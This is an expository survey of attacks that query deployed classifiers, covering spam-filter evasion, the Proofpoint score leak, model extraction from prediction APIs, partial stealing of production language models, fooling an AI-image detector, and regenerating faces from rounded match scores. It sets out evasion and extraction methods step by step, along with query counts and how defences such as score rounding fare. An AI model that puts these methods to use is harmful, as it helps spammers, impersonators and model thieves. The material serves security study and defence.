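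The attacker can still find an accepted email with few changes from the ideal spam without learning the weights, provided that every changed word counts equally. The attacker starts from the accepted email and lists the words in which it differs from the ideal spam. They then undo any change that isn't needed to get past the filter, and try to replace two changes with a single new one. Each successful step leaves one fewer change, and the attacker stops when neither kind of step works.

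The final email has at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its strongest change would have to outweigh the two weakest changes in the current email. The search would then have replaced those two changes with the stronger one and continued. A factor of two is a much looser guarantee than 1 + ε, and the attacker can't tighten it by sending more queries.

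### What the labels cost in practice

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean method on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which the volunteers who received them had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters used almost 290,000 features. They set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of the legitimate email in their test set, but thought the real error rate was lower because the volunteers had labelled their mail inconsistently.

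The simulated attacker could add or disguise words from one of three lists: 23,000 words from an English dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training messages, or 1,000 random English words that the filter used. Lowd and Meek measured each attack by the number of words changed. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list and compared the results with the true minimum number of changes, which they could calculate because they knew the filters' weights.

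| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary (23,000) | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary (23,000) | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Frequent (1,000) | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Frequent (1,000) | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
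| Random (1,000) | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random (1,000) | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half the time, the search evaded the filter with at most 17% more word changes than the minimum. It never used more than 1.5 times the minimum, below the guaranteed limit of twice the minimum. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because more of its words had large weights, so the attacker needed to change fewer words.

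These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker never found a first word that changed the label, because features outside the body of the email determined it. Lowd and Meek expected that a real attacker could usually avoid this problem by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails.

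The query counts are harder to judge, since the researchers ran everything on their own computers. An attacker who sent one test email a minute would need about six days for 9,000 queries, six months for 261,000 and twelve years for the worst case. In their conference poster, Lowd and Meek call the numbers reasonable and suggest sending the queries in parallel. They designed the method to be general and easy to analyse, and say someone who knew more about spam could use far fewer queries.

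An attacker who could see scores would have needed far fewer queries, because D + 1 scores are enough to recover a linear filter with D features, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues also point out in *Classifier Evasion*. With a list of 1,000 words, 1,001 exact scores would replace a median of 9,000 to 25,000 labels. The scores would also reveal every weight, which the attacker could reuse for the next message, whereas the label-only search yields one accepted email and leaves most of the weights unknown.

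### Filters with curved boundaries

A linear filter has a flat boundary, but many detectors don't. Some anomaly detectors accept whatever lies within a certain distance of typical traffic, so their accepted region is a ball. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, by the same group (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), extended Lowd and Meek's analysis to filters whose accepted or blocked region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of both regions of a linear filter.

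When the blocked region is convex, the attacker starts from the ideal email and picks a cost C to test. For each of the D features, the attacker submits two emails, one with that feature raised and one with it lowered, each by an amount that costs C. If the filter accepts any of these 2D emails, the attacker has an evading email at cost C. If it blocks all of them, it must also block every email that costs C or less, because those emails lie between the blocked ones. The attacker can therefore narrow down the minimum evasion cost by binary search on C.

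The attacker wants an answer within a percentage of the minimum, so the bisection works on ratios of costs. If G is the ratio of the highest to the lowest cost still possible at the start, it takes this many rounds, rounded up:

L = log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε))

If the cost is known to lie between 1 and 1,000 and the tolerance is 1%, L is 10. With 1,000 features, each round takes up to 2,000 queries, so 20,000 are always enough. A more careful version searches along one feature for several rounds before checking the others, so its query count grows with L + √L × D instead of L × D. This improves on Lowd and Meek's method even for linear filters. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an answer with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, which is 1,000 in this example.

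The problem is much harder when the accepted region is convex. Part of that region can cost less than C even if the filter blocks all 2D test emails, because the region can extend between them. Nelson and colleagues' best method samples the accepted region at random and repeatedly cuts away the part that is too far from the ideal email. Even ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, it needs D⁵ queries, which is 3.2 million for 20 features and 10¹⁵ for 1,000. The method counts as efficient because the number of queries is polynomial in D, but nobody could run it against a spam filter with 1,000 features.

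Learning the whole boundary of a general convex region takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with D, so an attacker who only wants to get one email through can succeed where extraction would fail. These results hold when the attacker measures an email's distance from the ideal email as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. If the attacker uses straight-line distance instead, even a convex blocked region can require exponentially many queries.

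All these methods assume that the filter stays fixed and always gives the same answer to the same email. They also assume that the attacker knows the features and can write an email with any combination of values. Nelson and colleagues list each of these assumptions as an open problem. For instance, different emails can have identical features, and some combinations of features correspond to no possible email. Nelson and colleagues are also unsure what happens when a filter retrains on the attacker's queries. If the filter learns to treat all the queries as spam, it may stop the attack but start blocking legitimate mail that resembles them.

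The attacker also risks detection, because queries arouse more suspicion as they accumulate. In the convex-region searches, the test emails spread out from the message the attacker wants to send, which makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer.

### Scores in the headers of bounced email

In 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers found a way to collect scores from a commercial filter, Proofpoint Email Protection. In March 2020 MITRE listed the weakness in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634.

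Proofpoint's product scores an organisation's incoming email and can write the results into a header, one of the lines of technical information that mail programs usually hide. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), customers mostly use this header to see the scores in the systems that handle the email next. The header was meant for administrators, and the sender would not normally see it.

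Bounce messages broke that separation. If someone writes to an address that doesn't exist and the customer hasn't set up Proofpoint to check addresses, Proofpoint scores the email, adds the header and passes it on. The customer's mail server finds no such mailbox and sends back a bounce message that contains the header. The sender can then read how Proofpoint scored the email, even though Proofpoint never offered a way to query the filter.

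*Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes gathering datasets of scored emails and training a "copy-cat model" on them. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces MITRE's account, gives more detail. The email headers contained several scores, and the researchers chose "mlxlogscore" because it correlated with the others. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails. If the scores were whole numbers, each could carry up to about 10 bits of information. The copy was a neural network that used which words an email contained but not their order.

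Neither account gives the number of emails or the accuracy of the copy, so we cannot compare the attack with Lowd and Meek's query counts or judge how faithfully the copy reproduced the score. The researchers fitted a general-purpose network to the emails they had collected rather than solving equations. This method does not require the original to be linear, but it does not guarantee that the copy matches the original on other emails.

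Once they had the copy, they could study which words raised or lowered its score without sending Proofpoint anything more. They then used what they learned to write emails that scored better on the real system.

Accounts of the outcome differ. MITRE's vulnerability record claims only that an attacker could write emails that "receive preferable scores, with a goal of delivering malicious emails". PromptRiskDB claims that the researchers got emails past the live system undetected. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, makes the same claim in almost the same words, so it adds little independent support.

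### Proofpoint's reply and the live threshold

Proofpoint accepted that all versions of Email Protection were affected but disputed how much the copy would help an attacker. It described mlxlogscore as an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. MLX, the engine that produced the score, detected only spam, and other parts of the product handled viruses and other malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of customers also used a second spam engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The company argued that nobody could reverse-engineer this engine by collecting scores in bulk.

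A set of mlxlogscores can show which words move the score and by how much, but it may not reveal the decision threshold. The mlxlogscore is an interim score, so there need not be a value at which the product starts blocking email. If the final decision combines it with other scores, the product could block one email and deliver another with the same mlxlogscore. The researchers' accounts do not report a blocking threshold.

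A bounce suggests that Proofpoint let the email through, since an email it had blocked outright would presumably never have reached the mail server that returned it. An attacker could note the lowest score among the bounced emails, but this would not be an exact cutoff because other engines are also involved. The sample would also contain too few blocked emails, which are the ones a spammer most wants to learn about.

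A spammer may not need to know the threshold, however. Proofpoint wrote that it did not use the interim score *directly*, so the score could still have affected the final decision indirectly. If it did, raising the score would have made delivery more likely, even for a spammer who didn't know the threshold. The size of this effect would depend on the weight of the other engines, and neither side published a test that measured it.

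The five-minute updates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Proofpoint didn't say in its reply how much mlxlogscore changed from one update to the next. If most words kept roughly the same effect for months, an old copy would still have been useful. Lowd and Meek had ended their paper by asking whether the knowledge that defeats a filter today would be of any use tomorrow if the filter retrained often.

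Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, or low, and MITRE's record gives the same figure. The rating reflects a difficult attack, a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. It covers the information leak but not any spam that the leak might help to deliver.

Proofpoint recommended two mitigations. The main one was recipient verification, which stops email for non-existent addresses before it reaches the server that would return it. The other, which the company called optional, was to stop adding the header. Proofpoint says that removing the header does not affect the product's ability to detect spam.

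Recipient verification stops outsiders from getting scores through bounces, but email that reaches real mailboxes still carries them. Someone with an account at a customer organisation could send themselves test messages and read the scores in the headers, unless a later system removed them. Removing the score header prevents both methods. An outsider with a test account would then see only whether each email arrived, as in Lowd and Meek's experiment, and the filter's rules might change several times before they finished their search.

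## Logistic models behind services that return exact probabilities

Proofpoint exposed its scores by accident, but by 2016 several cloud companies were selling confidence scores as part of a service. A customer uploaded a table of records, the service trained a classifier on it, and anyone with access could submit a new record and get a prediction. Florian Tramèr and colleagues compared five such services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned a confidence score with the label, but PredictionIO, an open-source system, did not.

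Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions, which gave those people a reason to copy the models. Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the cost of copying a logistic model depends on how many features it has, not on how many records it was trained on. A model that was expensive to train could therefore be very cheap to copy. The researchers tested this on public data sets, and their attacks on live services targeted only models in their own accounts.

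### Why d + 1 exact scores are enough

Take an invented loan classifier with two features: the applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, x₁, and the number of missed payments, x₂. Its score is the probability that the applicant repays, and the logit of that score is −1 + 0.5x₁ − 0.8x₂. The attacker knows that the model is logistic but doesn't know the three numbers. Three queries are enough to find them:

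| x₁ | x₂ | Score | Logit | What the attacker works out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.268941 | −1 | The constant is −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.731059 | 1 | The weight of income is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.549834 | 0.2 | The weight of a missed payment is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 |

The choice of inputs matters a little. If the third query had been an income of 8 with no missed payments, the logit would have been 3, which the attacker could have predicted from the first two answers. The attacker would still know nothing about how missed payments affect the logit.

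The same reasoning works for any number of features. Suppose the attacker submits inputs x⁰, x¹, …, xᵈ and takes the logit of each score. Subtracting the first equation from each of the others removes the constant b and leaves d equations for the d weights:

w·(xⁱ − x⁰) = logit(pᵢ) − logit(p₀)

These equations have a single solution if the d differences xⁱ − x⁰ are linearly independent. If they aren't, some direction v is perpendicular to all of them. The attacker could then add any multiple of v to the weights, adjust b to compensate, and get a different model that gives the same answers to every query. With only d queries there are d − 1 differences, so such a direction always exists, and the attacker needs d + 1 queries to rule it out. When the features are continuous, random inputs will almost certainly give independent differences, so the attacker doesn't need to choose them carefully.

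Tramèr and colleagues tried this attack on logistic models they had trained on six two-class data sets. The smallest data set had two features, and the largest, which describes mushrooms, had 112. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tested, and its probabilities were off by less than one billionth. At Google's minimum price, even the largest model would have cost less than ten cents to copy.

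Some of these models have more features than their records have fields. A logistic model can't multiply a weight by "divorced", so practitioners usually turn a question such as marital status into one yes-or-no feature for each possible answer, a method called one-hot encoding. The Adult data set, which the researchers used to predict people's income, has 108 features after this encoding.

The copies also reproduced the labels, because the label in all these models changes at a score of 0.5 and there was no separate threshold to find.

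### The same models with labels only

The researchers then removed the scores and tried Lowd and Meek's line searches on the same models. The searches took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, or about 50 per unknown, compared with one with exact scores.

They also tried a less systematic method, adaptive retraining. The attacker sends some random inputs, trains a copy on the labels that come back, and finds the inputs that the copy classifies with the least confidence. These lie close to the copy's boundary, so the original's labels for them are the most useful for correcting it. The attacker queries them, retrains the copy and repeats. With 827 queries on average, about 20 per unknown, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. This worked better than Lowd and Meek's method when queries were few, but theirs was more efficient when there were enough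 queries to run a line search for every feature.

Exact scores are more useful than the difference between 41 and 827 queries suggests. A copy built from the 41 exact scores gets both the labels and the probabilities right, while a copy built from the 827 labels gets nearly all the labels right but may have the wrong steepness.

However, neither method sets a lower limit on how many queries a label-only attack needs. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) cites an algorithm that, in experiments, learned the weights of a flat boundary to within an error of ε using roughly 2d × log(1/ε) labels. With 40 features and an error of 0.01, that is several hundred queries. This is far more than the 41 needed with exact probabilities, but hiding the scores still would not stop someone with a modest budget.

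A service that does the one-hot encoding itself also makes Lowd and Meek's line search unusable, even if the operator didn't intend this, because an attacker can submit "divorced" or "married" but nothing in between. Adaptive retraining doesn't need intermediate values, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no major loss of accuracy when they restricted it to ordinary records.

### More than two classes

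A logistic model with c classes has a separate set of weights and a separate constant for each class, so it has c(d + 1) unknowns. For each input it computes a raw score z for every class and turns these into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_c))

Each query returns c probabilities, one for each class. Tramèr and colleagues treated these as non-linear equations and used a standard optimiser to find the weights that fitted them best. With one query per unknown, the recovered model agreed with the original on every tested input. This took 260 queries on average and 650 for the largest model, which sorts handwritten digits into ten classes using 64 features.

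An attacker could probably use fewer queries. Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the sum in the denominator, so ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ, which is linear in the input. Then d + 1 exact answers determine the difference between every pair of classes. These differences fully determine the output, because adding the same amount to every z leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the digit model this would take 65 queries, a tenth of the number the researchers used. One of their own results also suggests that fewer queries can be enough. They copied a softmax model with 530 unknowns using only 265 queries, and the copy still gave the right label for 99.96% of the test records.

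Labels alone were far more expensive. Lowd and Meek's method doesn't work with more than two classes, so Tramèr and colleagues relied on retraining. They needed 26,000 queries on average, and 65,000 for the digit model, to get above 99.9% agreement. They also attacked small neural networks with 20 nodes in a single hidden layer:

| Model | Average queries, exact scores | Labels that agree | Average queries, labels only | Labels that agree |
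| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-class logistic | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Multiclass logistic | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.2% |

The networks took more queries partly because they had about four times as many unknowns. The optimiser can also settle on weights that fit the answers fairly well but aren't the right ones. With ten times as many scores, 54,100 on average, the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. Even 108,200 labels didn't achieve that, and the researchers doubted that a larger label-only attack would be cheaper than paying for predictions.

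The attack also recovered training data from a less common type of model, kernel logistic regression. This model's score depends on how similar the input is to certain stored training examples, so those examples are among the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model around 20 images of handwritten digits, solved 50,000 equations for its 1,490 unknowns, and recovered some of the images in recognisable form. None of the services they reviewed offered this type of model at the time.

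### Amazon's hidden preprocessing

Amazon's service used logistic models and didn't allow customers to download them. For the digit data, with the default treatment of numeric features turned off, the attack worked exactly as it had on the researchers' own computers. It took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

Amazon's default settings made the attack harder. They split the range of each numeric feature, such as age, into bins that each held the same number of training records, and the model gave every bin its own weight. When a customer submitted an age, the model used only the bin it fell into. An attacker who didn't know the edges of the bins couldn't write down the equations for the weights.

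As the age rose, the score stayed constant within a bin and jumped at the edge of the next, so an attacker could find each edge by bisection. The edges also showed how ages were distributed in the training data. Amazon accepted records with blank fields, which it encoded as zeros, so an attacker could submit a record with only one field filled in and get an equation with only one unknown weight.

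For the income model, finding the bins and solving the equations took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and 15 cents. The copy matched the original on every tested input. Amazon's documentation only partly described the preprocessing, so the researchers guessed the rest and checked each guess by testing whether the resulting copy was accurate.

All of this applies to the services as they were in 2016. Liang and Li (2023) retested the mainstream services in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* and report that many of their findings challenge earlier results, so the query counts above are a poor guide to the number an attack on a current service would need.

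### Decision trees and the scores that name their leaves

Equation solving doesn't work on a decision tree, which tests one feature after another until it reaches an end point, or leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and score. Small changes to an input therefore usually don't change the score, so there is no slope to measure.

If each leaf of a decision tree has a different score, the score identifies the leaf. Suppose a loan applicant with an income of 50 gets a score of 0.87312, and the same applicant with an income of 100 gets 0.91324. The two inputs must have reached different leaves, so the tree splits on income somewhere between 50 and 100. An attacker can find the split by bisection, checking only whether the scores differ and ignoring by how much. By repeating the search for every feature, and then from each new leaf, the attacker can map the whole tree.

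BigML let its customers sell access to decision trees. Tramèr and colleagues trained a tree with 26 leaves there on a data set of German loans, and recovered every path through it with 1,722 queries.

The researchers needed only 1,150 queries when they left some fields blank. If a record lacked the next feature the tree had to test, BigML returned the label and score for the point where the tree stopped, along with a list of the features it had used. An attacker can start with an empty record and fill in one field at a time until the answer changes, which reveals the feature the tree tests first. Repeating the procedure reveals each later layer.

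An attacker's search cannot detect when it crosses between two leaves that share a label and a score. A public BigML tree that predicts how people like their steak has 193 leaves but only 28 different combinations of label and score. An attack that filled in every field of each query stopped after 3,652 queries with much of the tree unexplored, and its copy gave the right label for 86% of random inputs. When the attack could also leave fields blank, it used 4,013 queries and its copy gave the right label for every tested input. A blank field can make the tree stop before it reaches a leaf and return the score at that point, and these scores helped to separate branches whose leaves looked alike.

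Tramèr and colleagues' analysis suggests that copying a decision tree from labels alone would be much harder than copying it from confidence scores, though they did not try it. If a tree has only yes-or-no features and every leaf has a different score, the number of queries needed to copy it from scores grows with the number of leaves times the number of features. With the best label-only method they knew of, the number of queries can double with each additional layer of the tree.

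### Rounding the scores

An operator might try to stop the copying by rounding the scores, since users who need scores rarely need many digits. Tramèr and colleagues tested this defense by attacking their multiclass logistic models again with probabilities rounded to between two and five decimal places.

Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack. BigML already rounded to five, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Rounding to three or two decimals weakened the attack, but it remained far more accurate than adaptive retraining on labels with the same number of queries.

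For probabilities near 0.7, rounding to two decimals shifts the logit by at most about 0.02, and rounding to four decimals shifts it by at most about 0.0002. The errors differ from one query to the next, so they partly cancel out if the attacker sends more queries than the model has unknown parameters.

The researchers measured success by how often the copy and the original gave the same label on test records. A copy whose logits are off by 0.001 gives a wrong label only for inputs almost exactly on a boundary, and most of the test records lay well away from one. The experiment therefore shows that rounding doesn't protect the decisions, but it provides less evidence about whether rounding protects the steepness.

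Coarser rounding probably weakened the attack somewhat because a model with many classes gives most of them very small probabilities. If the digit model gives "7" a probability of 0.0004, rounding to three decimals makes it 0.000, and the attacker loses an equation. With ten classes, this can happen several times in a single answer.

Rounding hurt the attack on classification trees much more, and for most of the trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined it. Two leaves with scores of 0.91324 and 0.91318 both return 0.9132 when rounded to four decimals, so the attacker can't tell them apart. With a logistic model, the attacker can recover the hidden digits by searching for the input at which the rounded score changes, but this doesn't work on a tree because it has no scores between those of the two leaves.

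The attack kept working on two of the trees until the scores were rounded to two decimals. One predicts a US state from tax records and has 51 possible labels, so leaves with the same rounded score often still have different labels. The other predicts whether Gmail will mark an email as important and has only two labels, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. Rounding the confidence scores also didn't protect trees that predict a quantity, such as a medical bill, because the prediction itself was different at every leaf. An operator would have to round the predictions too, which would make them less useful.

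### Copying only the last layer

Large neural networks are far from logistic in their raw inputs, but many end in a softmax layer, which is a logistic model applied to features that the earlier layers compute. An attacker can try to copy that layer alone. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, using commercial language models that returned log probabilities. They recovered the last layer up to transformations that don't change the output. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

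The attack is simpler if the earlier layers are public, because the attacker can then compute the features directly. In September 2026 researchers tested this on a classifier that predicts whether an image is a real photograph, came from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, or came from its successor SDXL. The classifier was a single softmax layer on top of CLIP, a public OpenAI model that turns an image into a list of numbers.

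The simulated attacker submitted images, received all three probabilities, and took the logarithms of their ratios. This gives linear equations in the CLIP features, which the attacker solved for the weights. In theory, as many independent images as there are features are enough if the layer has no constant, and one more if it does. With the copy in hand, the attacker looked for small changes to an image's pixels that would give it the wrong origin. The researchers compared the results with those of an attacker who had full access to the real classifier:

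| Queries | Typical error in the copied scores | Difference from the full-access attack, in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.003 | 0.036 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2,048 | 0.00000007 | 0.003 |
| 7,200 | 0.00000006 | 0.003 |

Between 1,024 and 2,048 queries, the error fell by a factor of about 18,000, as one would expect once there are enough equations to determine every weight. An attacker who only wanted to fool the classifier didn't need that precision, since every attack succeeded even with the copy made from 128 queries.

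The classifier got only 52% of the images right, when guessing would have got 33%. The algebra recovers the weights just as easily whatever the accuracy, but a weak classifier might be easier to fool, so the researchers trained a better version that was right 87% of the time. Attacks on this version that changed each pixel value by at most 2, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, still succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, whichever class they started from or aimed at.

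They also tested what happens when the service returns less. For this they added two more image generators and attacked three classifiers: a softmax layer on CLIP, a small neural network on CLIP, and a ready-made detector that also uses CLIP. For each type of answer, the attacker trained an imitation on up to 4,500 replies and used it to design the pixel changes, this time of up to 8 out of 255. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

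| What the service returns | Softmax layer | Small network | Ready-made detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities for all classes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One score for "fake" | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| Most likely class | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| "Real" or "fake" | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| "Real", "fake" or no answer if unclear | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Removing the scores alone did very little to stop the attacks. The imitation models trained on labels reproduced the scores badly, but most of the attacks they produced still worked, because a rough estimate of the direction in which to change the image was enough.

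Refusing to answer in unclear cases was the only restriction that made a large difference. It isn't obvious how much of this came from leaking less information, because the attacker also faces a stricter test: an altered image now has to get all the way past the unclear zone. The restriction also hurts honest users, who get no answer for the images they are likely to be unsure about. The researchers don't treat the low success rates as proof that the classifiers are robust, since a better attack might succeed more often.

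All these classifiers used features that the attacker could compute, and the attack depends heavily on that. The researchers also trained a different network, ResNet-18, directly on pixels and attacked it with an imitation based on CLIP features. The attacker had 9,000 replies, each with a single score. Of 117 generated images that the network had correctly classified as fake, 45 passed as real after the attack. None of 122 real photographs could be made to pass as fake. By comparison, over 90% of single-score attacks succeeded against the two classifiers built on CLIP. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers tested only one ResNet-18 network, trained once.

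## Face recognition systems that report match scores in steps

Engineers who build face and fingerprint systems were recommending coarse steps in match scores as a defense against attacks by 2000, long before cloud companies sold predictions by the query. A researcher later tested this advice by rounding a commercial face matcher's scores to three different step sizes and attacking it at each one.

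A face recognition system stores a template, a compact record of facial features, for each enrolled person. When someone claims to be an enrolled person, the system compares a new image with that person's template and computes a match score, which rises with the similarity between the two. This is the system's confidence score, though it often isn't on a scale from 0 to 1. The system accepts the claim if the score reaches the decision threshold. Operators usually choose the threshold by its false accept rate, the percentage of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.

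The software that requests the comparison often receives the score as well as the decision. Huber (2022), in *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty*, notes that people can read the distance between the score and the threshold as confidence in the decision, but this may mislead them when the operator has set the threshold to keep false matches rare. Testers also want scores, and in *API Requirements for Fingerprint SDK Biometric Evaluation* (2003), NIST told software makers not to quantize them (round them to fixed steps) because exact scores allow a more accurate analysis of performance.

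### Climbing towards a stranger's face

Adler (2004), in *Images can be regenerated from quantized biometric match score data*, credits Soutar and colleagues with describing, in 1999, a way to recreate a face from its template, which many vendors claimed was impossible. The method, called hill climbing, starts with any face. The attacker makes a small change to the image, submits it and keeps the change if the match score rises. After thousands of rounds, the image resembles the enrolled face closely enough to get a high score. The attacker doesn't need to know how the matcher works or how it stores its templates.

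Changing one pixel at a time would be slow, since even Adler's small images had 30,000 pixels. He used a public collection of photographs to calculate 100 eigenfaces, which are patterns of light and dark that approximate most faces when added together in different amounts. In each round, his program picked an eigenface at random, added it to the image at several strengths and kept the version with the highest score. The photographs didn't have to include the target or a lookalike.

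According to the slides for his talk, Adler used exact scores to attack three commercial products, and every regenerated image matched its target with over 99.9% confidence.

### The advice to return scores in steps

The BioAPI Consortium, a group of companies and government agencies, wrote a common interface between biometric software and the applications that use it. Version 1.1 of its specification, from March 2001, recommended returning scores only in discrete steps. The Open Group's *CDSA/CSSM Authentication* (2000), a standard based on BioAPI 1.0, had already given the same advice.

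The Open Group considered a "rogue" application that can call the matcher any number of times and read every score. It claims in its standard that returning scores in discrete steps "eliminates this method of attack". The reasoning is that a small change to the image normally leaves the rounded score unchanged, as in the spam filter with two-decimal scores, so the attacker can't tell which changes to keep.

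The next sentence of the standard says that the step size needed depends on the type of biometric and on the algorithm, but it doesn't suggest a size. An operator who wanted to follow the advice would therefore have to find a suitable step by experiment.

### Making the image worse to see what makes it better

Adler's reply relies on the points where a rounded score goes up. If the true score is just below such a point, even a small improvement will raise the returned score. The attacker can bring the true score just below that point by degrading part of the image.

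Suppose a matcher adds up the similarity of the four quarters of the face and rounds the total down to a whole number. The attacker wants to know whether a darker left eyebrow, in the top left quarter, would help:

| Image submitted | True score | Score returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting image | 18.20 | 18 |
| Darker eyebrow | 18.40 | 18 |
| Noise in the bottom right quarter | 17.95 | 17 |
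| Same noise and a darker eyebrow | 18.15 | 18 |
| Same noise and a lighter eyebrow | 17.75 | 17 |

On the clean image, the darker eyebrow doesn't change the returned score. With the noise, it raises the returned score from 17 to 18, so the attacker knows that it helps. They then remove the noise, keep the darker eyebrow and repeat the procedure with another change. The returned score for the clean image may stay at 18 for several rounds while the true score rises.

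Adler's program used bisection to find the smallest amount of noise that lowered the score by one step. The same search located the band edges in the one-dimensional filter. Hill climbing requires only knowing whether a change moves the image across an edge, not the score at that edge, so keeping the step values secret would not stop this attack.

The method requires the quarters of the face to contribute to the score more or less separately. In his slides, Adler attributes the method's success to the way biometric algorithms "sum up" matching characteristics. If noise around the mouth affected how the matcher scored an eyebrow, an edit to the eyebrow that raised the noisy image's score might not raise the clean image's score.

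### What the rounding cost the attacker

Adler ran the modified attack on five faces chosen at random from a NIST collection of police mugshots, using three step sizes for each face. The smallest step size was equivalent to no rounding. He mainly used one commercial matcher, and initial tests on three similar products gave comparable results.

Because every product has its own scale, he converted match scores into what he called confidence, the probability that two images with that score show the same person. He estimated it by comparing all the pairs of images in the database. The largest step, 1.0, changed the confidence by at most 10.6 percentage points. For a representative face, whose starting image had a confidence of 0.229, the results were:

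| Step size | Final confidence | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 (almost exact) | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 1.0 | 0.978 | 0.022 |

At the middle step size, rounding barely changed the attack's final result, but the attack took longer. At the largest step size, the final confidence was 11 times as far from 1 as it was with almost exact scores, but every run still ended with a confidence above 0.95.

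Each run made 135,000 comparisons over 3,000 rounds, or 45 per round. In each round, 15 comparisons tested different strengths of the eigenface, and the rest presumably went mostly into finding the right amount of noise. A run took 122 minutes on a 2004 desktop computer, at about 18 comparisons a second. This is practical for a rogue application running on the same machine as the matcher and template. A remote service that locked an account after a few failed matches would stop the attack almost immediately, whatever kind of score it returned.

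Adler concluded that rounding does not prevent the regeneration of images, but conceded that the image made with the largest step would not get past a system with a false accept rate of 1%. The image can fail despite a confidence of 0.978 because only one impostor comparison in 100 reaches the threshold at that rate. Many systems are stricter, so the coarsest rounding gave the protection against impersonation that the standard claimed, at least in these runs.

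Adler had two answers to this. First, such a large step also removes a significant amount of information that honest applications use, which is a real drawback for the operator. Second, a more refined attack would probably do better, since he had stopped after 3,000 rounds, used only 100 eigenfaces and divided the face into quarters arbitrarily. This is plausible, but he had not yet shown it.

### Guessing needs no score

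An attacker who only wants to be accepted can also submit photographs of strangers until one gets through, without seeing any scores. The average number of attempts is roughly one divided by the false accept rate. At a rate of 1%, that is about 100 photographs, so an attacker would have little reason to make 135,000 comparisons just to get past such a system.

Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues, in *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System*, made this comparison at stricter settings, using exact scores. Their version of hill climbing draws a group of random faces, keeps the ones with the highest scores and draws the next group from faces more like those. They attacked 200 accounts:

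| False accept rate | Accounts broken | Average comparisons, hill climbing | Average comparisons, guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 840 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 98.5% | 1,068 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 86% | 4,492 | 10,000 |

Using the scores reduced the number of comparisons the attacker needed by only 16% at the most lenient of these settings, but by more than half at the strictest. Guessing also requires a large collection of real faces, while hill climbing needs only a small set to start from. The 28 accounts that withstood the attack at the strictest setting would have been useless in practice, because the system also rejected other photographs of their owners.

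Coarser scores therefore do little to protect a system with a lenient threshold, since an attacker can get in without detailed scores. They help more when the threshold is strict, or when the attacker wants to know what the target looks like. In his slides, Adler gives the example of a security agency that lets another agency check faces against its watch list but doesn't want to share the photographs. The second agency might be able to regenerate them from the scores. Adler admits that the regenerated images don't look much like the originals, but says they reflect some important features and that averaging ten of the best attempts gives a better picture.

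### Locating a face from its distances to other faces

Rounding seemed a natural defense against hill climbing, which depends on small changes, but an attacker can also learn about a face by comparing it with many very different faces. *Synthesizing Face Images From Match Scores* (Swearingen, 2022) gives the example of an unknown face that has a match score of 0.2 with Alice and 0.6 with Bob. The face probably looks more like Bob, and scores against more people narrow down its appearance further.

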